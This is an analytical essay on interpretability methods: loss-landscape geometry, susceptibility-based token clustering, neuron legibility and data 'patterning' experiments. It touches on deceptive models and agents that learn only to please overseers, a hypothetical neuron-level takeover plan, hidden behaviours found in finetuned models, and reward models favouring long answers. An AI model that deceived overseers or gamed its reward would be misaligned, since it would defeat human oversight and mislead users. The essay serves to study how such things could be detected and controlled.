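A researcher can list the tokens on which the model improved most between two stage boundaries, but the list may mix several developments. Grouping the tokens separates these developments. The measurement determines which tokens belong together, but much of the meaning comes from the words themselves, which readers already understand. A person or another language model still has to recognise what the tokens in a group have in common, so these methods make interpretation much easier than a curve does but don't remove the need for it.

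People also influence the results earlier, when they choose the text. Gordon and colleagues took equal amounts from 13 sources. One source consists of computer-generated mathematics problems, and many of their clusters concern the fixed phrases in those problems. A different mixture would have produced a different catalogue. Patterns missing from the sample cannot appear in the catalogue, and rare ones may be left out because the algorithm rejects groups of fewer than 20 tokens. A pattern therefore has to occur, on average, at least once in every 39,000 sampled tokens.

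Reading the clusters works well here partly because the patterns are simple. Gordon and colleagues say that even their most abstract clusters are quite low-level, and a reader needs only a few words of context to recognise a closing bracket or a modal verb. If a model responded distinctively to situations where it could gain by misleading its user, the tokens in that group might all be ordinary words connected only by the situation, which was perhaps described pages earlier. Nobody has shown that a reader would spot that connection.

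### Groups with no visible pattern

Gordon and colleagues left two of their 510 clusters without a real label, listing one as "No description available" and the other as "Not clear". Some of the other labels do little more than name the token, such as the word "in" in various contexts. The average cluster size implies that about 36% of the sampled tokens belong to no cluster.

A group may look meaningless because sampling noise grouped its members, because it mixes two patterns, or because the common element lies further back in the text than the reader looked. The model may also be responding to a real regularity for which people have no concept. Reading more examples may not show which explanation is right, but repeating the measurement can narrow them down. If the same tokens stay together after fresh random walks, sampling noise is an unlikely explanation. The conductance test in larger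 models also needs no labels, so it works as well on the two unlabelled clusters as on the rest.

Researchers can use a stable group in several ways even if they cannot name it. They know its members and which components respond to them. They can track the loss on the group through training, and ablate those components to see whether loss rises more on the group than on other text. They can also use susceptibilities to choose changes to the training data.

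Researchers who leave a group unnamed mainly lose the ability to predict which tokens belong to it without measuring them. Anyone who knows that a group consists of closing quotation marks can find more of them in a new book without running the model. This works only if the description is right, which a set of examples may not guarantee. For an unnamed group, researchers would have to compute the model's response to each new token and check whether its nearest neighbours belong to the group.

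## Why geometry alone does not say what has formed

People could interpret the token clusters in Pythia-14M because the clusters consisted of text. Without the text, they would have had only numbers, which can be identical for two models that do opposite things. The argument below for this claim relies only on a simple symmetry of the loss and does not come from the literature on geometric signals.

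### Swapping "allow" and "refuse"

Consider a classifier whose last layer gives every possible label a score, using a separate row of weights for each label, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Write *w* for the full list of parameters and *L*(*w*) for the loss. Now make two changes:

1. In the data, shuffle the names of the labels, so that every example labelled *y* gets the label π(*y*) instead.
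2. In the model, move the row of weights for *y* to the position for π(*y*) and leave everything else alone. Call the new list of parameters *Tw*.

The altered model gives π(*y*) exactly the probability that the original gave *y*. If *L*′ is the loss on the renamed data, then

*L*′(*Tw*) = *L*(*w*)

for every *w*, not just at the minimum. *T* only reorders the entries of a list, so it also preserves the distance between any two parameter settings.

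The geometric signals depend only on losses and distances, so they cannot differ between the two models. The settings with loss within ε of the minimum fill the same volume before and after the change, which gives the same LLC. The Fisher matrix, whose trace Ji and colleagues measured, has its rows and columns reordered in the same way, so its eigenvalues stay the same. The slope of the loss also changes only in the order of its entries. If one training run starts at *w* and another at *Tw*, and both see the same examples in the same order, every checkpoint of the second run is a reordered copy of the matching checkpoint of the first. The exact LLC curves and stage boundaries are therefore identical, so a better estimator would not help distinguish the runs.

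In the smallest case, a filter reads a request and either allows or refuses it. Let *x* be 1 for a harmless request and −1 for a harmful one, and let the scores for "allow" and "refuse" be *ax* and *rx*. The labellers were careless, so only 90% of harmless requests are labelled "allow" and only 90% of harmful ones "refuse". The loss depends only on *a* − *r* and is lowest when this difference is ln 9, about 2.2.

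| | Original labels | Swapped labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights after training (*a*, *r*) | 1.1, −1.1 | −1.1, 1.1 |
| Harmless requests allowed | 90% | 10% |
| Harmful requests allowed | 10% | 90% |
| Loss | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| LLC | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Fisher eigenvalues | 0.18 and 0 | 0.18 and 0 |

If both runs start with *a* and *r* at zero, they have the same loss at every step, but one ends with a working filter and the other with a filter that does the reverse.

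The argument also applies to narrower measurements. *T* moves weights only within the last layer, so every component's refined LLC stays the same. Each example's susceptibilities also stay the same, so a clustering algorithm would produce the same groups, but with the new labels.

In a language model, output tokens also appear in the input, so you would have to swap two tokens throughout the text and reorder the input weights to match. The equality would still hold. If the tokens are "yes" and "no", you could say the new model has learned the same language with a different spelling. But someone who reads its answers as ordinary English will take every "yes" as a "no". Which description is right depends on how people use the words, and the landscape contains no information about that.

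The argument proves that no formula using only geometric quantities can always separate a wanted behaviour from its reverse. It does not prove that an honest model and a deceptive one have the same geometry. Deceiving someone may take extra computation, such as tracking both the truth and the listener's beliefs, and this might raise the LLC. However, many harmless skills would raise it too.

The symmetry also fails if both runs start from the same pretrained model, because that model already treats "allow" and "refuse" differently. Learning to reverse its behaviour might take longer and produce a different curve. But a developer could use that difference only if they knew what the pretrained model did.

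Mechanistic interpretability is open to the same objection. A complete circuit diagram without labels on its outputs would also be the same for both filters. In this example, the missing information is very easy to get, since one clearly harmful request would probably reveal it. Whether refusing is the right response is a separate question. Barez and colleagues point out that understanding a model's refusal circuits does not show what the model should value.

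### What the data settle

A defender of geometric signals can reply that anyone who measures a loss landscape has the data that define it. The swapped dataset differs from the original, and anyone who opens it will see harmful requests labelled "allow". Susceptibilities are tied even more closely to the data, because each one belongs to a particular token in a particular text.

This reply is correct for the filter, whose meaning came from a person who looked at the examples and understood them. But the data can show only what a structure does on the inputs they contain. Several rules may give the same answers on all of those inputs and different answers elsewhere, which philosophers call underdetermination by data.

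The addition network shows how little the training data alone determine which function a network learns. Training left out about 8,900 pairs, each with 113 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit the training pairs perfectly has more than 18,000 digits. The network learned two of these functions, the first by memorising the training pairs and the second by using rotations to add.

Safety researchers worry about rules that look equally good to the people doing the training. *decomposing independent generalizations in neural networks*, a post on alignment research, gives the example of an agent trained to make people happy. The agent could learn to do what accords with human values, or only what looks good to its overseers. If the overseers never make a mistake, the two rules produce the same actions during training. Similarly, two algorithms for matching brackets can agree on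 all the training data and disagree elsewhere.

Geometry cannot always tell such rules apart, even when the data are known and stay fixed. Suppose a new filter uses two facts about a request. Let *h* be 1 if the request is harmful and −1 if not, and let *m* be 1 if it mentions a weapon and −1 if not. The score for refusing, relative to allowing, is *uh* + *vm*. In the training data every harmful request mentions a weapon and no harmless one does, so *h* and *m* are always equal and the loss depends only on *u* + *v*. As before, 90% of the labels are correct, so the loss is lowest when *u* + *v* is 2.2.

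The slope of the loss is the same in *u* and *v*, so gradient descent always changes both by the same amount. A run that starts at (1, −1) ends at about (2.1, 0.1), and a run that starts at (−1, 1) ends at about (0.1, 2.1). Their loss curves and LLC curves are identical, but the first model mostly refuses harmful requests, whatever they mention, while the second mostly refuses requests that mention weapons. When asked how to store a hunting rifle safely, the first refuses 12% of the time and the second 88%.

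You can raise *u* and lower *v* by the same amount without affecting the training loss. This free direction is why the LLC is 1/2 and not 1. It is also the direction in which the model's answers to new kinds of request change. So at least some of the degeneracy researchers measure on training data may be differences in behaviour that don't show up on that data.

Measuring the geometry on new requests would not necessarily help. On the rifle question, one model is confident that it should allow the request and the other is equally confident that it should refuse, so their Fisher eigenvalues are the same there too. Their losses differ once someone supplies the correct answer, but that is ordinary testing, and a tester has to think of the rifle question first.

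The example deliberately uses two rules that take equal precision to represent. When one rule takes more precision than the other, the LLC can provide evidence about which one a model has learned. But researchers can use that evidence only if they already have candidate rules and know roughly what LLC each would have. The simpler rule also may not be the one the developer wanted. For example, "refuse anything that mentions a weapon" is simpler than most definitions of harm.

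### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell and the mathematician Max Newman debated a similar problem. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell held that we know only the structure of the physical world outside our perceptions, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts, and not what the parts or relations are like in themselves. Newman replied in 1928 that this would leave us knowing almost nothing about that world.

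If we know only that some relation arranges four things in a chain, the relation could be height, age or seniority. Any four things can be put in some order, and that order is itself such a relation, so knowing this amounts to knowing only that there are at least four things. Russell accepted the objection in a letter to Newman, but said he had never meant to limit our knowledge to pure structure. He had assumed that we also know some relations in space and time that connect our perceptions to other events.

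Only part of Newman's objection applies to loss landscapes, which he did not discuss. An LLC of 116.7 is far from trivial, because most networks of the same size will have a different value. Geometric measurements also use particular relations, such as distances between parameter settings and differences in loss, whereas Newman was criticizing the claim that there is *some* relation with the right structure. But his point that structure does not determine what the related things are still applies. Russell's response also resembles the reply from data. Both rely on something we know by other means to connect the structure to the world, and the connection is only as good as that knowledge.

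### Concepts without a name

The swapping argument works the same way whether or not people have a word for what a model has learned, and label-free methods can detect a structure in either case. But someone reading the examples can quickly infer a rule that also covers new text when the concept is familiar, and may not find any rule when the concept is unknown to people. The reply from data is much weaker for unknown concepts.

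It is easy to mistake a familiar concept for an alien one. In 2020 researchers described a neuron (a single unit inside a layer) in Inception v1, an early image-recognition model, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. It became the textbook example of a polysemantic neuron, one that seems to respond to several unrelated things. *what are polysemantic neurons* describes how researchers tested neurons like it for a unifying concept such as sleekness. A sleekness neuron should also respond to snakes and ferrets, but the researchers found responses only to cats and cars.

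Nick Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire and helped write the 2020 paper, revisits this neuron in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He now thinks it responds to a V shape, which a cat's face shares with a car seen at an angle. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, bullet-train noses and pool-table corners also activate it, and round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata had spent thousands of hours on the model, but said he saw the pattern in about five seconds once he looked for a single explanation.

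"Cats and cars" and "V shapes" are two rules that fit the same pictures. Only new inputs, such as pool tables, support the second over the first. But Cammarata revised the essay later that month to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they have the V in common.

In another case, Cammarata found a neuron in a much larger language model that fired on "pr", some encoded web addresses and some Bengali. thezvi, a newsletter on AI, quotes him as saying he thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses and found more "pr" words. So if a reader cannot see what a group has in common, that is only weak evidence that the concept is alien. A concept can also be understandable without having its own word. One of Cammarata's neurons tracks a feeling of righteousness when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. Probably no language has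 a word for that feeling.

Some of a model's concepts are probably new to people. The Google DeepMind researcher Been Kim looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a system that plays chess better than any human. *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026), a 72news.ru article about a new book on AI and science, describes how Kim chose a few concepts that human players did not use, checked that a weaker network could learn them, and showed grandmasters game positions where the concepts applied. The grandmasters then solved more puzzles correctly, and their comments suggested that they partly understood the concepts.

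This is encouraging because the players could apply an unnamed concept to new positions. But the players were among the best in the world, and Kim had already removed concepts that the weaker network could not learn. Chess also makes it easy to check whether someone has understood a concept. Kim says that chess puzzles have no obvious counterpart in science, and that scientists would hardly be satisfied with a method they could use but not explain to colleagues.

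A familiar word can be worse than no word, because it can hide that we don't understand the model's concept. In Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, says that when models write out their reasoning, they may use words that look like English but carry meanings we don't grasp. He was talking about text that models produce, but the same could happen with a label that a researcher gives to a cluster. If the label fits 95% of the examples, it will look right, but the other 5% may be where the model's concept differs from ours.

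There may also be no definite concept to find. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* examines a proposed definition of a feature as a property of the input that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. This definition assumes that the input has such properties before any network represents them.

### Causes and consequences

Researchers can usefully describe a structure without identifying it as a particular concept. They can record what activates it, what it changes in the model's output, and which other parts of the model feed into it or use it. This is close to interpretation in the third sense, stating the consequences for behaviour, but does not include the other two.

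*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example of why both the causes and the consequences of a neuron's activation matter. One neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on a prompt about the author of a Gospel. It looks polysemantic if judged only by what makes it fire, but in both cases it raises the probability of the token "John", for John the Ripper in the first and John the Evangelist in the second. An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention John.

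In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) mainly study a neuron by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and how later neurons use its output. They group its firings by these connections, and treat whether the texts that activate it have similar meanings as a secondary question. They do this partly because whether a neuron has one meaning or several depends on what the researcher counts as one concept.

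A description of this kind distinguishes the two filters. "On this group of requests, the structure raises the second output, and the second output blocks the request" is true of only one of them. The description does not need to name the structure or the group, but somebody has to know what the second output does in the world.

It also avoids some of the difficulty that Barez and colleagues call the ontology question. For example, researchers could explain the same circuit by how attention moves information or by breaking its weights into a few simple patterns, and it is unclear whether they should accept both. For someone who wants to predict behaviour, the two descriptions are equally good unless they predict different things for some new input.

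Researchers still have to decide what counts as one structure. *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, an essay by CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), argues that the field has skipped over this problem and needs a clearer account of what the units of computation are. Among other things, it suggests looking for parts that training keeps or removes together. Geometric signals might help, since researchers can measure them at every checkpoint without deciding what the units mean.

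The main weakness of this middle position is that it doesn't support predictions beyond the recorded cases. A list of cats and car fronts would not lead anyone to expect a pool table, but the description "V shape" would. The two weapon filters have identical records on every training request, so someone who wants to know how they differ needs a hypothesis about the rule each one follows, and a hypothesis that covers new inputs is already something like a concept.

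The record also includes only the consequences that someone measured. Most measurements go no further than the next token, so they miss the harm from misleading advice, which occurs only when the user acts on it.

We can partly measure how much labels add in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text without training a detector on labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained with labels. Shone and Dunlap chose the neurons partly by reading descriptions of them, so the comparison is not fully label-free.

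### If most neurons are legible

Geometry leaves out meaning, and how much this matters depends on how hard the meaning is to add later. Cammarata's essay gives the most optimistic recent answer. His team audited Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, and treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". They estimate that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

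Many researchers had explained polysemantic neurons by superposition, in which a network short of neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. Cammarata thinks most of these neurons instead start by detecting one pattern and then add related ones, which would be less troubling. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the mixture was arbitrary. This is a good reason to study training, with or without geometry.

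The 90% figure is uncertain. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the number depends on how far one goes into weak activations and on what one counts as "one thing". Neel Nanda, who led the study of the addition network and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the definition of a single meaning too loose, and several of the examples still looked polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

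Comparisons with earlier work also need care. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. He now estimates from a random sample of 500 neurons that about 70% have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so it doesn't explain the change. But the tools and the standard both changed, and nobody has yet separated their effects.

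Tigges and colleagues provide firmer evidence because they test whether descriptions predict anything. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Using these descriptions, a second model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, since almost any description of the right topic would pass. A harder test was to simulate a neuron's activity token by token from its description and replace the neuron with the simulation. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, relative to the most such a replacement could repair. The agents also wrote new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens, which is good evidence that the descriptions apply beyond the examples they were based on.

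Shone and Dunlap similarly found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges and colleagues still say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, so the disagreement is about how many there are and how much they matter.

Nanda's more serious doubt would remain even if every neuron had one clear meaning. He argues that it may be possible to understand some of what a neuron does, but hard to guarantee a complete picture. In Hindustan Times, he gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Researchers could label both neurons correctly without learning of the plan.

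The number of possible combinations grows with the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each token to prevent the loss from rising more than 2.9%, the increase that Tigges and colleagues had accepted. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, which is enough to form about 40 billion pairs. Most pairs will not matter, and Cammarata expects understanding to get easier as more of the model is explained, because each explanation constrains its neighbours. This is still a hope, and he calls the strongest version of it highly speculative.

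Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This is some evidence that a combination of neurons encoding a fact can be understood from what each neuron represents. A plan, however, might use parts that have no obvious connection with its purpose.

Another gap is in the text researchers use to check their descriptions. testingthewaters (2026) writes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that people wanted interpretability largely because models can behave in new and harmful ways outside their training data. Like the weapon filter, a description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text may still fail in the unusual situation a developer fears.

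Other researchers are more dismissive. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be true, because Hilton's is about how much of the whole computation people understand, while Cammarata's is about whether a neuron has a main job.

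If Cammarata is even roughly right, a developer loses much less by postponing interpretation than they used to. They could save checkpoints at the stage boundaries, see which neurons changed between them, and have AI agents describe those neurons. Shone and Dunlap have already done something similar with finetuned models, which are trained further for a particular purpose. They compared each neuron with its counterpart in the original model, and this helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

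Cheap interpretation would also weaken the case for geometric signals, because not needing interpretation matters most when interpretation is slow and expensive. If agents can interpret every neuron at every checkpoint, a developer might skip the LLC. The LLC would still be useful when interpreting every neuron is too expensive, and perhaps for structures that exist only in combinations of neurons, if geometric methods get better at finding them than they were in Pythia-1B.

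## Changing what forms without naming it

Even if interpretation becomes easy, researchers could still use geometric signals to change what forms in a model. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) propose doing this through the training data. A susceptibility predicts how the geometry responds to a change in the data. In patterning, researchers start with the change they want in the geometry and work out which data should count for more or less to produce it. In principle, they can do this without knowing what the affected structure does.

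### Running the measurement backwards

Let μ be a list with one number per component, for example each attention head's refined LLC up to a constant factor. Let *h* list the weights of the pieces of training data, and let χ be the table of susceptibilities. For small changes,

Δμ = χ Δ*h*.

In words, each component's change is a sum over the data, in which every piece contributes its susceptibility times its change in weight. To get a wanted change, we solve for the weights:

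Δ*h* = χ† Δμ(target).

Here χ† is the pseudo-inverse, which stands in for the ordinary inverse because most tables don't have one. A model has far more tokens than components, so many changes to the data would have the same effect on the structure. The pseudo-inverse gives the smallest of these changes. If no change can reach the target, it gives the one that comes closest.

The solution is simplest when the target lies along a single direction. The singular value decomposition splits χ into modes, each of which pairs a pattern across components, *u*, with a pattern across the data, *v*, and has a strength σ. If the target is *u*, the solution is

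Δ*h* = *v*/σ.

To strengthen that pattern in the model, you reweight the data along the matching pattern in the text. Weak modes need large changes to the data because the change is divided by σ, which is small for those modes.

Suppose that adding one unit of text P raises both head A and head B by 1, while one unit of text Q raises A by 1 and B by 0.9. To raise both heads by 1, you add one unit of P. To raise A alone by 1, you have to add ten units of Q and remove nine of P. This plan is also sensitive to small errors. If Q actually raises B by 0.95 per unit, the plan raises B by 0.5 instead of leaving it unchanged. In *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, Elliott and Murfet (2026) therefore recommend dropping or damping the weak modes.

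The equation holds for very small changes and for the theory's idealised learner. It also describes the region around one trained checkpoint, whereas the experiments below retrain models on the altered data. We can't tell from the mathematics whether the predictions still hold in those experiments.

### Preventing and speeding up the induction circuit

Wang and Murfet first tried patterning on the two-layer language model whose stages appear in the table above. Baker and colleagues had already connected the second-largest pattern in the model's susceptibilities to the induction circuit. Tokens that complete repeated phrases tend to have strongly negative scores along this pattern.

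Wang and Murfet multiplied the loss on tokens with scores below −2 by 0, 1, 2 or 4. Tokens with positive scores kept a weight of 1, and tokens in between got intermediate weights. They trained four models at each setting for about 20,000 steps. A weight of 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Weights of 2 and 4 made them form sooner and match repeated phrases more strongly. Models with normal weights usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

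A formula selected the tokens using measurements of a finished model, and the selection worked from the start of new runs. This is more interesting than the model learning little about copying, which is unsurprising when copying no longer lowers its loss.

A simple rule can also pick such tokens. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a program that ignores the loss on any token a model could predict correctly by copying what followed an earlier matching pair of tokens. These made up 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens. Writing the rule requires knowing what induction is, but it doesn't require measuring a model. Wang and Murfet's measurements took about 500 times as much computation as training the model, so they could only be worth making for a structure that nobody knows how to describe in a rule.

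The intervention also had side effects. With a weight of 0, the model responded somewhat differently to numbers, opening brackets and parts of words. When Wang and Murfet compared one model from each setting on ordinary text, the one with normal weights had the lowest loss and the one with a weight of 0 had the highest.

In two rougher experiments, the researchers edited the text by hand instead of using the equation. Replacing each run of spaces with a single space broke up the "spacing fin" that had appeared in the earlier plots of this model's responses. Lengthening runs of closing curly brackets made a similar fin grow for brackets. The researchers knew which text to change but didn't need to know how the model processes it.

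### Choosing between two bracket rules

A harder test is to choose which of two solutions a model learns when both fit the training data. Wang and Murfet used small transformers that classify strings of up to 40 round brackets as correctly nested or not. The training data leave out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in a wrong order. A model can therefore get every training example right by checking the nesting (Nested) or by only comparing the two totals (Equal-Count). Accuracy on the omitted strings is near 1 if the model learned Nested, which rejects them, and near 0 if it learned Equal-Count, which accepts them.

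As both rules fit the training data, the theory's idealised learner prefers the one with the lower LLC. The plan was to change the data so that the unwanted rule's LLC rose relative to the other's. Under some simplifying assumptions, the patterning equation then becomes very simple. To favour Nested, you give more weight to strings with a large value of

susceptibility for Equal-Count − susceptibility for Nested,

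and to favour Equal-Count you do the opposite.

From 30 trained models, Wang and Murfet picked the three with the highest held-out accuracy and the three with the lowest, then compared the two groups' susceptibilities on 1,024 training strings. The strings that most raised Nested's LLC were typically well nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, so Wang and Murfet called them "almost nested". At the other extreme, correct and incorrect strings scored about equally, but Wang and Murfet could see a clear pattern only in the incorrect ones, which had two extra brackets of one kind. They called these "almost equal". They then wrote programs to generate more strings of both types and replaced some of the original incorrect strings with these.

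People looked at the highest-scoring strings, described the ones they could understand and left out the rest, so the experiment did not use the computed weights directly.

| Training data | Intended effect | Measured effect on LLC | Mean held-out accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Raise it for Nested | Rose for Nested, barely changed for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
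| More "almost equal" strings | Raise it for Equal-Count | Fell for both, most for Nested | 0.497 |

The last column gives the average over 100 newly trained models for each dataset. With more "almost nested" strings, all 100 learned Equal-Count. With more "almost equal" strings, the average moved towards Nested, as intended. Equal-Count's LLC should have risen but fell, and the intervention still helped Nested because Nested's LLC fell further. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for an equation that describes very small changes.

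This result supports the idea that training favours the rule with the lower LLC. But the equation predicted the wrong direction of change for one of the two interventions, which is a reason for caution about using it. Someone who looked only at the new models' accuracy would have thought that both interventions had worked as planned.

The intervention that fully succeeded was also the less useful one. A developer building a bracket checker would want the model to learn Nested, but the intervention toward Nested reached an average accuracy of only about a half. Wang and Murfet think the fully successful intervention was stronger because "almost nested" strings were rare in the original data, so adding some made more difference.

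Anyone who has the held-out strings could add some to the training data with the right answers. Wang and Murfet avoided this to show that examples on which both rules agree are enough to steer training. This would help a developer who has no examples that separate a good rule from a bad one. But such a developer also couldn't sort the trained models by rule, as Wang and Murfet did. The developer might be able to sort them by their susceptibilities instead, and would then have to decide which group to use.

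### A reward model that prefers long answers

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to a real problem in a much larger model. A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train chatbots. Many reward models score answers too highly for being long or for using formatting such as headings and lists. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, an open language model, on 74,508 pairs of answers in which one was marked as better.

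They measured the bias with a benchmark called RM-Bench. In its Easy comparisons, the better answer is also longer or more heavily formatted. In the Normal comparisons, both answers have the same style, and in the Hard ones, the worse answer is longer or more heavily formatted. A model that relies on style does well on Easy and badly on Hard.

Here μ contained the model's average loss on each of the three splits, taken over a random walk around the trained checkpoint. It did not contain the geometry of any component. The target was to raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Normal and Hard, in the proportions 2, −1 and −2. The equation gave each training pair a weight. About 5% of the weights were negative, and Wang and colleagues swapped the better and worse answers in those pairs before retraining the model. A second target treated five subject areas separately, which gave 15 losses instead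 of three.

| Accuracy (%) | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original data | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Target with 3 losses | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Target with 15 losses | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

These are averages over five runs, and RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark. If a model stopped using style but was otherwise unchanged, we would expect it to score about the same on Easy, Normal and Hard. Some of the fall on Easy is therefore a sign of success. With the simpler target, the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17.

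The averages don't show how much the effect varied by subject. In ordinary chat, the simpler target nearly removed the gap, with accuracy at 65.5% on the Easy comparisons and 65.9% on the Hard ones. On code, it changed almost nothing. On harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, it reversed the bias. Accuracy there fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on Easy and rose to 89.1% on Hard.

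Wang and colleagues found that this fall came mainly from how the equation weighted training pairs with short refusals. Such questions should get a helpful answer rather than a refusal, and refusals are short. They searched the training data for typical refusal phrases and found 2,112 pairs in which the worse answer was a refusal less than half as long as the better one. The equation had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 overall, and 27% of their weights were negative. For the pairs with negative weights, retraining taught the model to prefer the refusal. When they reset all 2,112 weights to 1, the fall shrank from 44 points to 13, and the gain on Hard remained. The target with 15 losses avoided nearly all of the fall but lowered the RewardBench 2 score more.

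The closest competing method, SteerRM, suppresses formatting features inside a reward model while the model is in use, so the model needs no retraining. Its best gain on Hard was 10.3 points, or 13.2 with features chosen using examples from RM-Bench. The 13.2 is the fairer comparison with patterning's 14.2, because patterning also used RM-Bench. The two methods were tested on different reward models, so I would treat them as about equally good.

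Wang and colleagues also tried weights based only on the difference in length. In a single run, accuracy rose to 72.0% on Hard but fell to 46.3% on Easy, and the RewardBench 2 score fell by 9.4 points, compared with a fall of 1.5 points with patterning. This suggests that patterning does more than penalise length. But they tested only one strength of the length penalty and acknowledge that another might work better.

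The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Wang and colleagues tried several targets and strengths on RM-Bench and also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing. The strength they chose was far outside the range where the equation should hold, since the predicted changes in the losses were about as large as the losses themselves. They use the equation as a guide to the direction of the change and determine its size by experiment.

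Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200s, which are high-end AI chips. The same weights also raised scores on Hard by 16.0 points for a smaller Gemma 2 model and 13.6 for a larger one, but by only 2.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture.

### Where people used labels

| Step | Induction circuit | Bracket rules | Reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
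| Choosing what to measure | No label: attention heads | Label: models sorted by rule | Label: benchmark splits |
| Estimating susceptibilities and finding the direction | No label | No label | No label |
| Choosing the target | Label: more or less induction | Label: which rule to favour | Label: less reliance on style |
| Changing the training data | No label: weights from scores | Label: descriptions of strings | No label: weights from the equation |
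| Checking the result | Label: tests for induction heads | Label: held-out strings | Label: two benchmarks |

People used labels at two of the five steps in the induction experiment, four in the bracket experiment and three in the reward-model experiment. Dividing the steps differently could change these counts, but in all three experiments people needed to know what they were trying to change and whether they had changed it.

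So these experiments show control with fewer labels, which is still useful. Nobody had to sort thousands of answer pairs by hand or work out how the reward model recognises a long answer. The label for the target could also be quite loose. RM-Bench tests for both length and formatting, but among pairs of similar length, the weights from the simpler target had almost no correlation with formatting, so the intervention seems to have been mostly about length.

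The induction experiment comes closest to controlling what forms without naming it. If Wang and Murfet had chosen the second-largest pattern only because of its rank, and given the tokens at one end a weight of 0, they would still have prevented the circuit from forming. They also report a number that could be used to check the effect without labels. The second-largest pattern accounted for 2.96% of the variation in a model with normal token weights and 0.98% in one where those tokens had a weight of 0.

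However, this check is unreliable because the patterns were calculated separately for each model, so the second-largest pattern may not represent the same thing in both. In a model with a weight of 4, that pattern accounted for only 2.16% of the variation, less than normal, even though that setting produced stronger induction heads. A better test of control without naming would start with a structure that nobody understands, such as one of the two unlabelled clusters in Pythia-14M. Researchers could reduce the weight of its tokens, retrain the model and see whether the same tokens still form a group.

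That would show that people can change a structure they have not named, though they would still need a reason to want the change. Resolution, a research organisation that Murfet co-founded, makes the same distinction in its launch announcement, which says singular learning theory "might give us the knobs", meaning when to intervene, "but not the settings for those knobs", meaning what the model should do.

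### "Undo whatever formed here"

One kind of target needs no name at all. Suppose a signal changes sharply between two checkpoints. A developer could measure every component at both and ask for the reverse of the difference:

Δμ(target) = μ(before) − μ(after).

After going back to the earlier checkpoint, we would also have to change the data, because the same data would probably produce the same structure again. We can use the patterning equation to work out how. I don't know of any experiments with this target, but existing ones suggest several ways it could go wrong.

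The developer might remove something valuable. In the small language model, undoing stage LM4 would remove the induction circuit, one of the most useful things the model learned. A stage can also contain several developments, as LM2 did, and this target would reverse them all.

Suppressing one structure might cause a worse one to form. Training still rewards the model for getting its examples right, so if one solution becomes harder to learn, the model may learn another. For example, a developer might notice a structure in a bracket model and add data to suppress it, without knowing that it was Nested. They could get 100 models that all use Equal-Count. Accuracy on the training examples would be as high as before, and the problem would show up only on strings that the developer had no reason to test.

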